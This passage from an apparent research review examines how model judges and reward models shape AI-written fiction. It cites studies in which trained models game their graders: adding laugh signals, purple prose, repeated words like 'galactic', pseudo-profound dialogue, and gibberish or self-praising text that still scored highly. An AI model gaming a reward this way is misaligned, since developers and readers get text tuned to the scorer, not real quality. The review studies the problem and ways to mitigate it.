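The scoring prompt may also be partly responsible. When a commenter asked Claude 3.7 about the cat joke, it gave 6 out of 10 but couldn't explain what was funny. When the commenter added that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, Claude gave it 3 and criticised its random turns. Another commenter got much the same criticism from Claude but a score of 7, so a judge can notice that a text is incoherent without lowering its score much.

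Developers can prohibit known tricks for raising a judge's score. *jokegen2 1t rl*, which used Qwen3-8B to grade a much larger model's jokes, prohibited laugh signals because the larger model would otherwise learn to add something like "lmao" to everything.

### Stories trained on a judge's scores

*POLARIS* describes training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write stories, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The rubric adds marks for six merits, including a distinctive voice and thematic richness, and deducts marks for faults. Models trained towards the merits "produced systematically purple prose", so the researchers added overwrought language to the faults. This is direct evidence that a model judge's scores can make fiction more ornate.

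The penalty didn't fully solve the problem. Two annotators scored 60 texts, some of them non-fiction, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the trained model to the original in 67.5% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, so training on the judge's scores had improved the writing overall. But they found the language heavy and full of jargon, and repeatedly noted contradictory details and confusing transitions.

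In one story, a hacker on a first date describes the conversation as a network connection, with a successful handshake and "Zero packet loss". An annotator enjoyed it but complained of "logical incoherence throughout the story". GPT-5.4, the automatic grader, gave the story 7 out of 20 for avoiding overwrought language but 15 out of 20 for coherence. Similarly, EQ-Bench's judge had detected the excess in the Rita Mae Brown story but not the failed metaphors.

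Gemini 3 Flash also seems to have overrated the model it had trained. Its comparisons gave the trained model an Elo rating of 1,419 and the larger Qwen3.5-27B a rating of 1,285, which normally means the higher-rated model would win about 68% of the time. The annotators preferred the trained model 51.2% of the time, which is close to even. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

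Jia and colleagues had a better result with their judge, which compares two texts at a time. The judge matched the known preference only 57.5% and 54.8% of the time on two sets of Chinese writing. Even so, human evaluators preferred a model trained on its choices to the same model before this training in 47 of 166 comparisons, preferred the earlier version in 13, and rated the rest as equal. The judge's errors may have been mostly random and so done little harm.

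### Training on reward models

Jia and colleagues also used a conventional reward model, fitted to about 200,000 preference pairs. It was more accurate than their judge on the same two sets, at 64.7% and 62.8%, but training with it gave much worse results. Some of the writing model's responses turned into gibberish. On average, 22% of a response's text explained how well it met the request, compared with less than 5% for a model trained on the judge's comparisons.

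The model that had produced gibberish still got the highest score in the comparison on WritingBench, a benchmark that uses a model to grade responses. It scored 8.87, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. A separate reward model, which closely matched human evaluations, gave it a low score. The WritingBench result is probably the most extreme example of a model grader rewarding bad text, but the writing model had been trained with a different scorer. Two automatic scorers can therefore overrate the same bad text, as Claude and whatever judged GPT-5's drafts may have done.

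*RLMR* trained its reward model on 200,000 human choices between pairs of texts. When a model was trained on this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. People did not prefer this model's responses to those of a second model that was also penalised for breaking instructions. In a comparison of 200 responses from this model with the second model's, with ties allowed, they chose the second model's outright in 45.5% of cases.

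Neither of these projects reported meaningless metaphors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the fault Heilig described. The team trained a Qwen model on short stories for 200 steps, using a reward model that Fein and colleagues had fitted to Reddit votes. The reward rose throughout, but the Qwen model's score on EQ-Bench peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

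In a second run, they tried to catch such habits as they appeared. Every five steps, a more capable model, GLM 5.2, read 32 stories and looked for faults that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller judge then checked every new story for these faults and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it found. The first fault, added at step 10, was "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters exchanged dramatic lines that contradicted each other, such as "I want to die." and "You are dead." This created "the illusion of depth without coherent meaning". Later additions included garbled text and societies that existed only as metaphors for an emotional lesson. With these penalties, the model finished at 60.5.

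This experiment supports the human-approval explanation, because the original reward was based on people's votes and still appeared to favour false profundity. But it doesn't show that the voters would have liked the dialogue. They had voted on stories by people, and the reward model had to generalise from those votes to machine-written text, where Fein and colleagues had found it only slightly better than chance. The fault also appeared so early in training that Qwen may already have had it. Nobody checked the result with human readers, and GLM 5.2, which proposed the penalties, also did the EQ-Bench grading.

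Together, the experiments show that a model judge's scores can cause ornate or absurd writing, as the fourth link requires. They also show that a reward model based on human choices can go wrong in similar ways, so a model judge isn't the only possible cause. None of the experiments involved training a model as capable as GPT-5.

### Whether judges prefer predictable stories

Heilig's explanation requires judges that reward surprising phrases, but earlier research had found signs that they prefer predictable ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite one study in which model judges scored predictable text higher than people did, and another in which a judge preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing. If post-training strengthened this preference, a judge would push writers towards familiar images, and GPT-5 would have been unlikely to call a phrase a dress without buttons.

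Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in September 2026 by following two families of models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. The models are small, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and versions from each stage are public. Each family starts with a base model, which is trained first to imitate example answers and then on pairs of ranked answers. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and removing a few empty responses left 1,389 stories.

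They measured each story's predictability with a surprise score. Another language model reads the story one token at a time, and the score depends on the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a story of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A lower score means a more predictable story. The reading model also needs the prompt, because otherwise the opening words are hard to predict and short texts look unusually original. Without the prompt, a one-word story, "Silence", scored 6.2.

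Training made the writing more predictable in both model families. The surprise score for Zephyr's stories, measured with OLMo-2's base model, fell from 2.105 to 1.581 after the imitation stage, so the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12% to 21%. OLMo-2's trained versions wrote stories that were 7% to 9% less surprising than its base model's.

Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers did not ask for a written verdict. They showed the model two stories followed by an unfinished sentence, "The more creative response is Response", and measured how likely it was to continue with A or B. They did this in both orders and averaged the results, then repeated the test with "better" in place of "creative". For each judge, they fitted the equation

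$$p_x = a + b\,(S_x - S_y) + c\,(\ln L_x - \ln L_y)$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, and $L$ is a story's length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed.

When asked which of two stories was better, OLMo-2's base model had a $b$ of −0.057, and the final version had −0.069. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 in surprise, so the base model's preference for the more predictable one was about 2.3 percentage points, and training added only half a point. Zephyr's $b$ moved in the other direction, from +0.024 to +0.076. The estimates are uncertain because there were only ten prompts, but the researchers calculated that any shift towards predictable stories was probably no more than about 5 percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most in surprise.

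Training didn't noticeably teach these judges to punish surprise, which removes one objection to Heilig's explanation. But the result doesn't show that they learned to reward surprise, because the two stories in each pair came from different training stages. A judge that seemed to prefer less predictable stories might have preferred some other difference between the stages' writing.

### "More creative" and "better"

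Before interpreting the judges' choices, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that the judges could distinguish a story from scrambled text. They put the words of each of 60 stories in random order and asked every judge to choose between the original and the scrambled copy. A judge passed if it chose the original at least 80% of the time.

| Judge | Chose the original as "more creative" | Chose the original as "better" |
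|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| After imitation | 47% | 97% |
| After ranked answers | 47% | 98% |
| Final version | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| After imitation | 13% | 88% |
| After ranked answers | 40% | 98% |

Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but all five trained judges failed when asked which was more creative. OLMo-2's trained versions mostly answered "A" regardless of which text was in that position. After imitation training, Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two possible answers, so the answer format wasn't the problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", without requiring the text to have any value.

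A judge like this, asked to reward creativity, would favour novelty even when it made no sense. It could give a random image more credit than a sensible one in the same draft, and training would then do nothing to keep the images meaningful. Something similar seems to have happened to Qwen's jokes once originality earned marks, though GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than this judge. A rubric that uses a word such as "original" without also requiring sense can therefore reward nonsense.

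However, a finding about small judges doesn't transfer easily to the models leading companies would use. Only one of the five trained judges strongly preferred scrambled text, and a far more capable model would be very unlikely to mistake a shuffled word list for a story. None of the real stories the judges compared was as broken as the scrambled text, and the same Zephyr version could choose sensibly between real stories. When asked which of two was more creative, it picked one about a silver pitcher over one that repeated its own prompt and broke off at "I wish".

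A judge could also pass the test with "better" without being able to tell an empty metaphor from a meaningful one, because shuffling the words destroys the grammar, while the line about the dress is grammatical. These judges often missed even larger problems of meaning. When one of two stories answered a different prompt, they chose the relevant one as better only 50% to 70% of the time. Heilig's GPT judges also preferred grammatical nonsense when he asked about literary quality rather than creativity.

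### Apparent intention and sentence structure

A judge may also excuse a senseless line because it looks deliberate. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 grade 30 texts, ranging from novels by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts, and analysed the reasoning it wrote before each grade. Moëll summarises its standard as "intentionality over correctness". R1 gave clear, accurate news writing about 6 out of 10 and literary prose that took risks 9 or 10. This standard is defensible for literature, but a judge has to infer intention from the text, and a strange metaphor can look intentional even if it means nothing.

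A model's written reasons for its scores may not match what determines them, so Moëll rewrote five famous passages to weaken one quality at a time. For example, the version of the passage from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with weaker vocabulary replaced "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger". R1 then scored each version five times.

| Change to the passage | Average loss out of 10 |
|---|---|
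| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All changes together | 5.64 |

Plainer words barely lowered R1's scores, even though its reasoning often cited precise word choice as a strength. Breaking up the sentences lowered the scores a great deal. Vocabulary also had the least effect on the scores given by a second model, Qwen's QwQ. This could help explain why a judge might accept the line about the dress, which has an elegant structure and only one clearly wrong noun. But Moëll's substitutes kept roughly the original meaning, and words that made no sense might have lowered R1's scores more.

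Removing the imagery lowered scores by only half a point, much less than would be expected if model judges strongly favored metaphors. The passages may be a special case, since R1 named the author or work for most of the famous literary texts it graded and might have scored them on reputation. Moëll also had no human readers for comparison, so it isn't known whether people would have reacted differently.

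### Noticing a fault and giving it weight

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model judges choose a winner for each of 50,013 pairs of responses and separately compare the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. This separated the judges' assessments of each attribute from the weight they gave it. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, a figure that excludes two judges strongly influenced by the order of the responses.

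They then estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge:

$$P(\text{judge chooses A}) \approx \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ indicates which response has more of attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in reward models. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. Training against different judges could therefore produce different styles, which makes it harder to attribute GPT-5's prose to a preference that all model judges share.

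Cao and colleagues also improved a judge without retraining it. They kept its attribute comparisons and calculated new weights from examples of the desired choices, which raised average agreement with the reference answers from 66.5% to 72.0%. If a judge of fiction already detects purple prose, as EQ-Bench's judge did, a developer could use the same method to give that attribute more weight.

Reweighting can't help with faults the judge doesn't detect. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time, and on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Deciding whether a metaphor makes sense is probably more like these checks than like noticing that a text is long or ornate. Cao and colleagues didn't test this, because they studied general responses to users, not fiction.

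### Whether avoiding clichés leads to strange metaphors

GPT-5 used few stock AI phrases, so another possible explanation was that a penalty on clichés had pushed it towards strange metaphors. Suppose that 80% of the comparisons in a model's drafts are clichés, 5% are fresh and sensible, and 15% are fresh but meaningless. A penalty that removes only the clichés leaves the other two groups. If the ratio between those groups stays the same, 75% of the remaining comparisons are meaningless.

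The numbers are invented, but the effect requires only that strange comparisons are easier for a model to write than good new ones. Qwen may be an example, since its jokes went from worn-out to absurd when originality began to count.

Nik Khah and Bahreini have the most relevant evidence on how hard it is to write stories that are both unpredictable and coherent. They needed good but less predictable stories to test their judges further, and tried three ways of getting them from Zephyr's final version. One was to ask it for a response that it would give with a probability below 10%. It wrote melodramas about apocalypses and hidden rooms, which were no less predictable than its usual stories.

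Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable but also damaged them. In one, a map shows a river that, in the next line, hasn't existed for centuries, and the narrator then asks how it can be missing from the map. The two researchers, who read without knowing which story was which, preferred the ordinary version in all four pairs they sampled and thought it more creative. They then read four of the least predictable stories from Zephyr's ordinary output. Two were badly incoherent, but another was the better story in its pair. Unpredictable writing can be good, but this small model didn't produce it reliably. The result is only suggestive, because there were eight pairs and the researchers were the only raters.

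Other evidence counts against the explanation, or at least limits it. *POLARIS* attributes its model's purple prose to training on the qualities the rubric rewarded, not to the marks it deducted for clichés. Baldo and colleagues penalised habits as they spread, including repeating lines from the prompt and adding sentimental epilogues, and their model's EQ-Bench score improved. But they also penalised pseudo-profound dialogue, so the model could not avoid another penalty by writing that instead. A program that only counts stock phrases would not prevent this substitution.

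OpenAI hasn't said whether it penalised clichés when it trained GPT-5. If it did, the penalty could have removed familiar images while a model judge failed to mark down their meaningless replacements. A developer could separate the two effects by training copies of one model under four conditions: with a program that penalises stock phrases, with a model judge, with both and with neither. Expert readers who didn't know which copy had written each story would then count the failed metaphors. If the program alone produced as many as the judge alone, Heilig's explanation would be much weaker.
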